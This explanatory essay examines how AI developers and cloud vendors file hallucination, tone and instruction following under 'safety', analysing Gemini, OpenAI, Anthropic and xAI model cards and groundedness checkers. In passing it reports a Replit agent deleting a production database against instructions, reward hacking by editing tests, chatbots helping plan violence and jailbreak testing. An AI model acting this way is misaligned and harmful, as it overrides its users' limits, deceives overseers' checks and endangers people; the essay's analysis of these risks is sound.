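# How enterprise framing folds product reliability into the meaning of AI safety

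## What is the difference between a safe AI system and a reliable one?

A safe AI system exposes nobody to an unacceptable risk of harm, while a reliable one consistently does what its makers intend. Companies often report the two properties together. "Enterprise framing" is the habit, among companies that build, sell and test AI for business customers, of counting measures of reliability as measures of safety. These measures include how often a model states something false, whether its refusals sound preachy, and how well it follows instructions. The habit is easy to fall into because the two properties overlap. Unreliability makes some systems dangerous, though it makes others merely annoying.

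In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that a customer could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but Air Canada's policy allowed no applications after travel. Moffatt paid full fare both ways, and when the airline refused the refund, he took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The airline argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot told people, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

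The other case is different in kind. Las Vegas police announced in January 2025 that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. Fortune ran the Associated Press's account as *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025).

A company that runs chatbots could count false answers and harmful answers on one "safety" dashboard and publish a single score that improves when either becomes rarer. Someone reading that score would not know whether the chatbot had become more accurate about refunds or less likely to help someone build a bomb.

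### What engineers mean by the two words

Safety engineers had definitions of "safe" and "reliable" long before chatbots. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft product standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. It treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and harm means injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. This definition doesn't require zero risk, so a kitchen knife can be safe if most societies accept the number of cut fingers that come with it, as they do.

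So a judgement of safety always includes a judgement about how much risk people will tolerate, and it depends on where the system is used. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) takes the same definition as its baseline and argues that the concept has since expanded beyond it. The paper stresses that there is no universal standard of acceptable risk and that each industry sets its own. A model that drafts prescriptions could have the same error rate as one that drafts birthday cards, but only the prescription model would worry a safety engineer.

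Three smaller points in the ISO/IEC guide matter for AI. The guide requires standards to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so a maker cannot dismiss a danger merely because it comes from customers misusing the product. It also asks standards writers to keep the roles of quality and safety distinct, though it accepts that a standard may need quality requirements so that products meet the safety requirements consistently. Finally, it urges caution with "safe" as an adjective and prefers "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because the plainer name describes the helmet's purpose without implying anything more.

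Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines reliability as the "ability to perform as required, without failure", for a given interval and under given conditions. The words "as required" mean that somebody has to write down what the system should do before anyone can count its failures.

### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

Neither safety nor reliability implies the other. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, defines safety as the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Leveson calls the assumption that making a system more reliable makes it safer one of the most pervasive in engineering, and says it is false.

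Leveson's best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during descent, they produced spurious signals, which was expected. The onboard software treated the signals as a sign of touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines, so the lander crashed. The legs and the software had both performed correctly, but the designers had not considered how the two would interact. A system can also be reliable as a whole and still be unsafe. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that makes its product on schedule for years while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood.

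A chatbot can be reliable but unsafe. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten leading chatbots with prompts containing clues that the user was planning violence. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity's chatbot helped in 100 percent of them and Meta AI in 97 percent. If the requirement is "answer the user's question", a chatbot that helps every time is extremely consistent, and making such a system more consistent would make it less safe. The percentages don't measure how good the help was.

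The more familiar case is the reverse, a system that is unreliable but safe. A coding assistant that proposes broken code one time in ten is unreliable, but if a programmer reads every proposal before running it, most of the errors lead only to a second attempt. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that coding assistants have been widely adopted despite their imperfect reliability because the human reviewer acts as a backstop. An AI agent, which takes actions such as editing files or issuing refunds with little supervision, may be unacceptable with the same 90 percent success rate and no reviewer. The same model is less safe without the reviewer, even though its success rate hasn't changed.

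Safety and reliability can also conflict. Leveson gives the example of a system that must either retreat to a fail-safe state, which protects people, or continue its task at a higher risk of an accident. An AI customer-service agent that stops and calls a human whenever a request looks odd will complete fewer requests but also do less damage.

Writing safety into the requirements removes much of this distinction. If a chatbot's specification includes "never help an attacker", then a chatbot that helps one is unreliable. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) takes this approach. Its definition of failure covers privacy breaches, unauthorised actions and unsafe tool use as well as wrong answers, and its definition of reliable behaviour includes detecting that the system's reasoning lacks support and handing the case to a person. Leveson would instead separate *requirements*,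 which come from the mission, from *constraints*, which limit the acceptable ways of carrying it out. A chemical plant's mission is to make chemicals, and one constraint is that it must not poison the neighbours. Either scheme can work within an engineering team, but a claim of "99 percent reliable" means little to an outside reader who has not seen the list of failures it covers.

### Two assistants

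A more reliable AI system can be less safe. In a hypothetical trial, a company tests two customer-service assistants on 10,000 requests each. Assistant A makes 500 errors, each of which costs $20 to fix. Assistant B makes 10 errors. Nine also cost $20 each, but in the tenth, B deletes a customer's records, at a cost of $2 million.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 10,000 requests | 500 | 10 |
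| Error rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| Cost of the worst error | $20 | $2,000,000 |
| Total cost | $10,000 | $2,000,180 |
| Average cost per request | $1 | about $200 |

B is fifty times more reliable than A when measured by error rate, but its errors lose two hundred times as much money. A business that could easily absorb A's $10,000 loss might not survive B's. B's loss is larger only because of one expensive error. If every mistake cost $20, B would have both the lower error rate and the smaller loss, and we wouldn't need separate words for safety and reliability.

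One deletion is weak evidence of how often deletions occur, and B's true rate may be lower. But for B's expected losses to fall below A's, deletions would have to occur less than about once in two million requests, which would make the one observed very unlikely. A short test would probably miss the problem. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 requests has roughly a 90 percent chance of containing no deletions. The testers would see about fifty errors from A and perhaps one from B, so they would buy B.

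Rabanser and colleagues cite a real incident of this kind, in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live production database despite instructions forbidding it. When they tested 15 models, partly on simulated airline customer service, the most common breach of the rules was a wrong charge or refund, and severe breaches were rare. The airline test had 26 tasks with five standard runs of each, which is far too few to reveal an event that happens once in 10,000.

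The paper lists safety as one of four dimensions of reliability but leaves it out of the overall reliability score. That score averages the other three: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, and predictability, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. Safety is left out because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent would look fine in an average. The paper reports safety separately, multiplying the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations and subtracting the result from one.

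Even that formula rates the more dangerous assistant as safer. The severity scale has three steps, 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, so the worst possible error counts only four times as much as a mild one. B's deletion cost 100,000 times as much as its other mistakes. If every error by the two assistants is a violation, and the $20 ones are low in severity, A scores 0.9875 for safety and B scores 0.9997. This is only a minor criticism of Rabanser and colleagues, who also break violations down by severity and treat any worsening in safety as a hard constraint. But it does show that counting a number as "safety" instead of "reliability" doesn't settle which system is safer unless the number reflects how bad the worst case is.

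### The other terms

Several terms in this debate describe the quality of a model's answers. A *hallucination* is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. The Air Canada answer is a standard example, although the airline never told the tribunal what sort of chatbot it was running, so nobody can be sure that a language model invented the rule. *Groundedness* is how far the documents given to a model support its answer. An answer can be fully grounded and still false if, for example, the refund page it draws on is out of date. *Tone* is the manner of a model's answers or refusals, such as whether they sound preachy. *Instruction following* is how well a model does what its user, or the business deploying it, asked. This is useful in most workplaces but dangerous when the user is planning an attack.

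*Misuse* means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, defines *deception* as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal. A chatbot that gets a refund rule wrong by mistake is not deceptive in this sense, because it induces a false belief without pursuing a goal. *Loss of control* means AI systems acting outside human direction in ways that people cannot readily stop or correct. The report's term *loss of control scenario* is narrower and covers only cases with no clear path to regaining control. *Reward hacking*, also called cheating, means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task as intended, as when a coding agent edits the tests so that its broken program passes them.

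*Alignment* means making a system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. Sources differ on whether the intentions that count are the developer's, the user's or society's. Even a perfectly reliable agent can be misaligned. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share.

A *guardrail* is a filter or check placed around a model to block or correct its inputs, outputs or actions. Many guardrails serve *content safety*, which means preventing outputs that a policy forbids, such as hate speech or sexual material. A *model card* or *system card* is a document a developer publishes about a model's abilities, limits and tests. Critics use the term *safetywashing* for presenting general improvements in capability as progress on safety.

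Real cases do not always fit these distinctions. A lawsuit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a "personalized plan" for killing him. If this is true, a fault in how the product talked to its user led directly to it helping with a crime. There can also be reasons other than sales to group reliability with more serious problems. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) placed "reliability issues" and "loss of control" in the same chapter, on malfunctions, and gave malicious use a separate chapter. Bengio and colleagues likewise call a system safe when it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. On that definition, a hallucination is a safety problem if it is likely and harmful enough to matter.

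### Two questions to test

Critics of enterprise framing make two separate claims. One is that a better "safety" score misleads buyers, regulators and journalists into concluding that serious harm has become less likely, when the model has only become more accurate or more polite. Testing that claim requires examining what goes into the scores and whether they change with the risk of harm.

The other claim is that the labels divert money, staff and attention from misuse, deception and loss of control to product quality. Evidence for this has to come from budgets, hiring, published research and release decisions, and it has to show that the work on graver risks would otherwise have happened. Either claim could be true without the other. Every customer might misunderstand a mislabelled score while the researchers' work stays the same, or everyone in a company might know exactly what the score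 measures and still spend the year improving it.

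## What do AI developers report as safety when they release a model?

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all test whether their models will help with dangerous requests, and count the results as safety. They differ on whether product quality also counts. Google has listed tone and instruction following among its safety evaluations, and OpenAI has reported its models' factual errors on a safety page. xAI organised the risk tests in its Grok 4.20 card around malicious use and loss of control.

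These results come mostly from model cards and system cards, in which each company chooses its own tests and headings. The cards can lack detail. In April 2025, after Google published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Fortune reported that an AI governance expert had called its information on safety evaluations "meager". But even a card with little detail shows what the company classifies as safety.

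### Google's table, row by row

Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the cheaper models in Google's Gemini family. The "Ethics and Safety" section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) has a table of results from five internal safety evaluations, all scored by software. Each result is the change in percentage points from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google gave one set of results for the April preview version and another for the version on general release in June.

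| Row | What the test measures | April preview | June release | June result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety | Violations of content policies | +4.1 | +8.7 | Worse |
| Multilingual safety | Violations across several languages | −0.49 | +1.55 | Worse |
| Image-to-text safety | Violations in answers to images | +9.6 | +12.9 | Worse |
| Tone | "Objective tone" of refusals | +10.1 | +12.7 | Better |
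| Instruction following | Following instructions "while remaining safe" | +30.1 | +33.5 | Better |

A plus sign means a regression in the first three rows and an improvement in the last two. Google coloured improvements green and regressions red, which helps, but readers still have to know that +12.9 for image violations is a regression and that +12.7 for tone, directly below it, is an improvement.

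Google published no overall score. If we reverse the signs of the violation rows, so that plus always means better, and average all five rows, the June model scores 4.6 points "safer" than its predecessor. The three content rows alone average 7.7 points worse. Tone and instruction following account for the whole difference between these two averages, and most of it comes from instruction following.

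The content policies cover child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit material, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific or medical consensus. Under the medical rule, a false statement can itself be a violation, such as recommending a useless cancer treatment. Inventing a refund policy would not break that rule. A safety engineer might similarly sort errors by the harm they could do.

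The tone row is harder to defend as a measure of safety. Google does not define "objective tone" in the card, but *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's technical report on the same family of models, presents as an achievement giving safe responses without "lecturing end users". Lectures are annoying, and on a subject such as suicide, one might discourage someone from asking for help. But for most forbidden requests, a preachy refusal protects people as well as a polite one.

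There is a better reason to include instruction following in the table. Google had trained the 2.5 models to follow instructions more closely, and it explained that new models were more willing to engage with prompts that earlier ones "may have incorrectly refused". The row therefore seems to measure, at least partly, how rarely the model refuses without good reason. This helps readers interpret the violation rate, because a model that refused everything would have no violations but would be useless.

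The two versions also suggest a trade-off. All five numbers rose between April and June, so the model followed more instructions but also broke the content policies more often. Comparing two versions of one model can't establish that the first change caused the second, but we would expect this pattern if a greater willingness to comply caused both. Readers can see the possible trade-off when the rows are printed together, but calling all five numbers "safety" obscures it by giving the benefit and the drawback the same name.

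Under "Known Safety Limitations", Google DeepMind wrote that the main ones were "related to tone", because the model could come across as "preachy". If safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, preachiness is a strange choice for the main limitation of a model whose content violations had risen on all three tests. Google's position was that the extra violations hardly mattered, which is the only way it could justify that choice.

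### How serious were the extra violations?

Google's staff reviewed the answers that the software had flagged and concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives (acceptable answers wrongly marked as violations) or "not egregious". The "not egregious" losses came mostly from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative work such as historical fiction. This is plausible, because a novelist writing about Germany in the 1930s needs some characters to say hateful things, and a crude filter would flag their dialogue.

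False positives can explain a rise only if the new model attracted more of them than the old one. If the software wrongly flags five answers in every hundred from both models, the mistakes cancel out when Google subtracts one rate from the other. The new model could well have attracted more false flags by answering borderline prompts that the old model refused, since a plain refusal gives the software little to flag. Google's account is therefore plausible, but the card has no figures for how many flags were false, how many were real but mild, and how many were neither.

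The better evidence for Google's view comes from its "assurance evaluations". Evaluators outside the model's development team ran these and withheld their prompts from the team so that nobody could train the model to pass. They found that the model performed similarly to Gemini 2.0 Flash on the content policies, including child safety. Google gave no numbers for this either.

The card also gives no absolute rates, so a rise of 8.7 points could mean that violations went from 1 percent to 9.7 percent of test answers, or from 30 percent to 38.7 percent. Google's only published indication of severity is the phrase "non egregious" beside two of the scores.

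### How the table changed

By November 2025 Google had made the labels more exact. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) uses the section heading "Ethics and Content Safety" and replaces the 2.5 Flash card's instruction-following row with one called "unjustified refusals". The new name is an improvement because an unjustified refusal is a specific side effect of trying to make a model safe, whereas instruction following is a general virtue in a product. Tone stayed in the table and was still there in September 2026, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).

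| Row | Better if | Gemini 3 Pro, against 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash, against 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety | Lower | −10.4 | −0.4 |
| Multilingual safety | Lower | +0.2 | +5.4 |
| Image-to-text safety | Lower | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| Tone | Higher | +7.9 | +0.2 |
| Unjustified refusals | Lower | +3.7 | +1.1 |

The "better if" column comes from the 3.8 Flash card, where Google printed "lower is better" or "higher is better" beside each score. Without these labels, the refusals score in the Gemini 3 Pro card was hard to interpret. Google described that row as measuring the model's "ability to respond to borderline prompts", which would make a plus good, but it marked the +3.7 "non-egregious", a label it otherwise used for regressions. The 3.8 Flash card is still confusing in one place, because its footnote explains how to read the score for instruction following, a row that is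 no longer in the table.

One small edit, by contrast, may have moved the tone test even further from safety. The test covers the tone of "model refusal" in the two 2025 cards and of "model responses" in the 3.8 Flash card. If Google meant the change literally, the test now measures the model's tone in general, but Google may only have been tidying the wording.

Google's written summaries are more favorable than its numbers. It wrote that Gemini 3 Pro outperformed its predecessor "across both safety and tone", which correctly treats the two as separate, but results on two of the three content tests had become slightly worse and the claim rested on the large gain in text. It described the 5.4-point rise in Gemini 3.8 Flash's violations across languages as a slight regression. A month earlier, the card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* described a 1.17-point rise in text violations as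 performing "similarly" to the previous model.

Readers cannot add these changes up to get a trend, because each card compares a model with a different predecessor. Google also warns that results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards because it keeps improving the tests. A customer who read every card could not tell whether Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks the content policies more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

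The list of weaknesses did become more serious. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind named the main risks as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and possible "degradation" in long conversations, and did not include preachiness.

### What Google keeps out of the table

In these cards, Google puts hallucination under "Known Limitations", a general list of faults, and never counts it as a safety result. The 2.5 Flash card lists it alongside weak causal reasoning, and the 3 Pro and 3.8 Flash cards list it alongside "occasional slowness or timeout issues".

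Google treats accuracy as a capability when it reports accuracy scores. The benchmark table for Gemini 2.5 Flash has two rows labelled "factuality". On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the model scored 26.9 percent, down from 29.9 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On FACTS Grounding, a test of groundedness, it scored 85.3 percent, up from 84.6 percent. Google left both results out of the safety table, even though the second was an improvement. Critics of enterprise framing therefore have reason to object to how Google treats tone and instruction following, but little reason to object to how it treats hallucination.

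Google DeepMind handles severe risks through a separate process, the Frontier Safety Framework. It published the first version in May 2024 and the current one, 3.1, in April 2026, according to its *Frontier safety* page. The *Frontier Safety Framework* divides the risks into misuse, which includes weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and a second group that combines misalignment with the automation of AI research. Google sets "critical capability levels", which are thresholds of dangerous ability at which it requires its strictest precautions. In April 2026 it added "tracked" levels in some areas, according to an update to its post on the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025).

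The Gemini 3 Pro results show how much this kind of assessment differs from a tone score. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set of cybersecurity tests, enough to reach an early-warning threshold, but it completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google judged that it had not reached the critical level. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model gave accurate and "occasionally actionable" information, but generally nothing new or complete enough to help an attacker significantly. In exploratory tests for misalignment, it solved 3 of 11 challenges on situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and 1 of 4 on stealth.

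Developers often base this assessment of a smaller model on results for another model. Google did not run a full set of frontier tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash for the card. It relied on results for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, reasoning that a less capable model was unlikely to reach a threshold that a more capable one had not reached. For Gemini 3.8 Flash it relied on results for 3.7 Flash, because it had found no material increase in the relevant abilities. The reasoning is sensible in both cases, but it means that buyers get a tone score measured on the model itself, while the score for help with weapons comes from a different model.

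Google has been writing much more about severe risk for its larger models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is more than 90 pages long, compared with eight for the entire 2.5 Flash card. About 40 of those pages cover misuse and the safeguards against it. The chapter on loss of control includes an alignment assessment, part of which covers "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Specification gaming is another name for reward hacking.

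The Argon report doesn't show what happened to the tone row, because Google has previously published content-safety scores and severe-risk assessments in different places. For Gemini 3 Pro, it put the table of content-safety scores in the model card and the details of the severe-risk assessment in a separate document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an independent comparison of company documents, also identifies a third part, a supplement on methods. A journalist who reads only the model card will see the full table, including tone, but only a summary of the severe risks.

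### OpenAI's changing headings

OpenAI openly classes hallucination as a safety issue. Its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page launched in May 2025, gives results under four headings: disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and instruction hierarchy. OpenAI described the hallucination tests as measuring "when a model makes factual errors". That description does not require the errors to be dangerous, so getting a footballer's birthday wrong counts as much as getting a drug dose wrong.

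OpenAI's introduction to the hub said that the tests measured "safety and performance", so the company could reply that hallucination is a measure of performance. But the page's title doesn't mention performance, and a CNBC story carried by NBC Miami also dropped the distinction. It introduced the hub as a place for "safety results" and named hallucinations first among the tests.

*Instruction hierarchy* is narrower than instruction following, despite the similar name. A chatbot can receive instructions from three sources: the system message, the developer who built the application, and the user. The test checks whether the model obeys the higher-ranking source when two conflict. For example, a school might deploy a tutoring chatbot and tell it never to give away the answers. If a pupil then types that the teacher has changed the rule, a model that respects the hierarchy still withholds the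 answers, while one that merely follows instructions might reveal them.

The hierarchy matters for safety when the higher-ranking instruction prevents harm, for example by forbidding help with weapons. It is also a commercial feature because it lets a business control what its chatbot says. A single score covers both uses. According to eWeek, models on the hub scored between 0.50 and 0.85 when system and user instructions conflicted, and between 0.15 and 0.77 when developer and user instructions did. If these are proportions of correct responses, the weakest model followed the developer's instructions in about one conflict in seven. That would worry any business, but the danger depends on what the developers' instructions were.

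OpenAI kept the same grouping that October in a more technical document, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), which reports on two models for classifying content. Its chapter "Observed safety challenges and mitigations" contains sections on disallowed content, jailbreaks, instruction hierarchy, hallucinations and hallucinated chains of thought (a chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers).

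In a safety update from the period of GPT-4o, OpenAI said that its models had become "significantly safer over time", and attributed this partly to "building smarter models which typically make fewer factual errors". It also credited resistance to harmful requests and its investment in safety work. The first explanation counts an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety, without any evidence that the errors were harmful.

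OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* presents fewer hallucinations and better instruction following in its introduction as reasons why the model was "more useful for real-world queries". This is the ordinary commercial description, and it seems the right one for most factual errors. But OpenAI has not been consistent, because it described the same property as a safety challenge in another document.

More recent OpenAI documents give more prominence to severe risks. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* opens with ratings under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none as reaching that level in AI self-improvement.

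When OpenAI updated these models in August 2026, *GPT-5.6 August Updates* gave disallowed content and mental health as examples of safety evaluations. OpenAI ran those evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings, to capture the great majority of everyday use, and ran capability tests at maximum effort to find the upper limit. The choice is reasonable, but the safety scores therefore describe typical behaviour, and the models might behave differently when they reason for longer.

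With GPT-6, OpenAI has emphasised how its models behave when they act on their own. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. This result is encouraging, though a simulation built from OpenAI's own coding work may not resemble what customers ask for. OpenAI also monitors for such behaviour whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost". These measures are much more closely related to loss of control than a count of factual errors is.

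### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards for the tests. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, the tests covered instruction hierarchy, jailbreaks, hallucination and deceptive behaviour.

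That list looks like OpenAI's choice of tests, because three of the four areas were already headings on its safety hub. Anthropic had recently published its own list for the same two Claude models in its *Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 System Card* (2025). The abstract mentions safety tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's counterpart to Google's and OpenAI's frameworks for severe risk. It also mentions tests of behaviour around violations of Anthropic's usage policy, evaluations of specific risks such as reward hacking, and "agentic safety" evaluations for models that write code or operate a computer.

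The two lists overlap on harmful requests, because jailbreak tests and usage-policy tests both check whether a model will do what its developer forbids. They differ in that OpenAI's tests included hallucination and Anthropic's included reward hacking. Both faults make a product worse, and a customer who receives broken code may not care which one caused it. But reward hacking is more directly connected to loss of control, because a model that hacks its tests is getting around the check that was supposed to catch it.

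The choice of tests also affected which models looked safer. Technology Magazine reported that Claude was very good at obeying system-level safety rules but more vulnerable to creative jailbreaks. A company that tested only obedience to system-level rules would have thought better of Claude than one that tested only jailbreaks, and both could have called their work a safety evaluation.

When OpenAI (2025) announced the findings that August, its one-sentence summary listed "misalignment, instruction following, hallucinations, jailbreaking, and more". It used "instruction following", the name of an ordinary product quality, for the test of whose instructions should prevail. This was probably shorthand, but it shows how easily a term with some safety content can lose it when an announcement summarizes a technical report.

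### xAI's two axes

Elon Musk's company xAI uses headings that look much more like the concerns of safety researchers. For its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI assessed "safety-relevant behaviors" along two axes, malicious use and loss of control. It tested separately for capabilities that could serve both good and bad ends, in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in cybersecurity, and in harmful manipulation. The earlier *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) similarly emphasizes serious abuse, and describes safeguards against requests that would make it easier to develop weapons or that involve self-harm or child sexual abuse material.

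Well-chosen headings like xAI's don't make a model safe. Customers can run Grok 4.20 as a single agent or as several agents together, but xAI tested it in single-agent mode unless it stated otherwise. A group of agents could behave differently from one agent, so a reader would need to check which mode each result describes. Google's table has a questionable heading, but its numbers at least show the model getting worse.

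The companies' headings compare as follows.

| Developer and documents | What it files under safety | What it files elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini cards, 2025–26 (Google DeepMind) | Forbidden content, tone, and instruction following or unjustified refusals; severe misuse and misalignment under a separate "frontier safety" heading | Hallucination, under known limitations; factuality and groundedness scores, among capability benchmarks |
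| OpenAI: safety hub, 2025 (OpenAI) | Disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations, instruction hierarchy | Fewer hallucinations and better instruction following also appear as usefulness, in the GPT-5 card |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 documents (OpenAI) | Disallowed content, mental health, catastrophic risks, misaligned behaviour | Capability tests, which it runs at maximum reasoning effort |
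| Anthropic: Claude 4 card, 2025 (Anthropic) | Severe-risk tests, usage-policy violations, reward hacking, safety of coding and computer-using agents | — |
| xAI: Grok 4.20 card, 2026 (xAI) | Malicious use, loss of control, dangerous dual-use capabilities | Supported languages, under capabilities and intended use |

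## What do the AI safety tools sold to businesses measure?

Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell businesses access to AI models, along with software that checks what the models produce. Some of these checks look for hateful or violent text, or for attempts to trick the model. Others look for answers that are invented, irrelevant or bad for the customer's brand. Microsoft and Google present all of this as safety. The rankings that compare models for buyers are narrower, and mostly measure how often a model produces forbidden content when asked.

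### What the cloud companies put under the label

Azure AI Content Safety is a filtering service on Microsoft's cloud, and its documentation lists eight features. Two scan text and images for sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm, and two more let customers define their own categories. Prompt Shields looks for attempts to manipulate the model, and another feature looks for known text such as song lyrics. The remaining two are groundedness detection and task adherence, which checks whether an AI agent is about to do something nobody asked for.

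Microsoft has more or less acknowledged that some of this is quality control. Its catalogue entry *Azure AI Content Safety*, last updated in September 2024, describes a "safety system" that detects "potential risks, threats, and quality problems".

Microsoft has since broadened the name on its product page to "Foundry Safety", after Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, but its documentation still uses the old name. A regional version of the page uses an intermediate name, "Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane", which Microsoft can't have used much before November 2025, when it announced the Control Plane in slbird's *Foundry Control Plane* (2025). The newest name is probably only a few months old, since Microsoft did not use it in *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026), a long post from June about its tools for making agents safe.

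The five features at the top of the page are worded identically under both headings, but in the FAQ Microsoft now defines Foundry Safety as including red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and controls on agents. Dropping "content" from the name is reasonable because the product does more than filter content. But it also means Microsoft now sells hallucination detection as part of "safety" in general.

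Google Cloud's safety overview for businesses that use Gemini lists four groups of risk: content, brand safety, alignment, and security and privacy. Brand safety risks include output that doesn't match the customer's tone or that endorses a competitor. If a car dealer's chatbot praises a rival's cars, the dealer has a commercial problem, but nobody is in danger, and the shopper may even benefit.

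Google Cloud describes alignment risks in one sentence: "Generated content may be irrelevant or inaccurate." By that description, a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours for a shop would count as an alignment risk. Google DeepMind lists the same fault as an ordinary limitation in its model cards, and it uses "misalignment" for one of its severe risks.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells similar filters as Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. The Stack reported that when AWS added a check for hallucinations, AWS called it a fifth safeguard and said customers could use it to "improve response quality". That description is accurate. Amazon looks for many of the same faults as Microsoft, so the technology doesn't force a company to call the check "safety".

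| Fault | Microsoft | Google Cloud | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, violent or sexual content | Harm category filters | "Content risks" | Content filters |
| Attacks on the model | Prompt Shields | "Security and privacy risks" | Prompt attack detection |
| Unsupported or inaccurate answers | Groundedness detection | "Alignment risks" | Contextual grounding check |

### How does software detect an invented statement?

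Microsoft's groundedness detector does not look up whether a statement is true. It compares the statement with documents that the customer supplies. Microsoft trained a language model on a standard task called natural language inference, which means judging how a claim relates to a text. In outline, the method has four steps:

1. Split the answer into separate claims.
2. Set each claim beside the source documents.
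3. Have the model judge whether the source entails the claim, refutes it or is neutral, meaning that it does neither.
4. Combine the judgements into a verdict or a score.

Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot has the product sheet for a drain cleaner. According to the sheet, the cleaner contains sodium hydroxide, and users should wear gloves, leave the cleaner in the drain for 30 minutes and rinse with cold water. A customer asks how to use the product, and the chatbot's answer contains four claims.

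| Claim in the answer | Judgement |
|---|---|
| The cleaner contains sodium hydroxide. | Entailed |
| Wear gloves. | Entailed |
| Leave it in the drain for 30 minutes. | Entailed |
| Never mix it with an acidic cleaner. | Neutral |

The source supports three of the four claims, so the simplest score is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. The unsupported claim is true, and it is the most important safety advice in the answer because the two chemicals react violently. If the shop's developers deleted this warning, the score would rise to 1.0, but the answer would be less safe.

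If the fourth claim is instead "Rinse with boiling water," the product sheet refutes it, and a customer who did it could be splashed with caustic liquid, but the score is still 0.75. A developer who blocks every answer below 0.7 will let both versions through, while a cutoff of 0.8 will block both. No threshold can separate the helpful warning from the dangerous mistake, even though the classifier judged them differently in step 3.

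Commercial scores may be more sophisticated than this. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* tells customers to set a threshold between 0 and 0.99 but gives no formula for the score. It explains that the basic tier lowers an answer's score for any information that isn't in the source, including "reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing". The drain-cleaner warning would therefore lose points, and a phrase like "Happy to help!" might too. A newer tier penalizes reasoning and conversational phrasing less.

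AWS also scores relevance, or whether the answer addresses the question. In its example, a user asks for the capital of Japan and the model replies that the capital of the UK is London. The reply is true and grounded but irrelevant. AWS tells customers that the software will treat an answer below either the grounding or the relevance threshold as a hallucination, so the term covers even true replies like this one.

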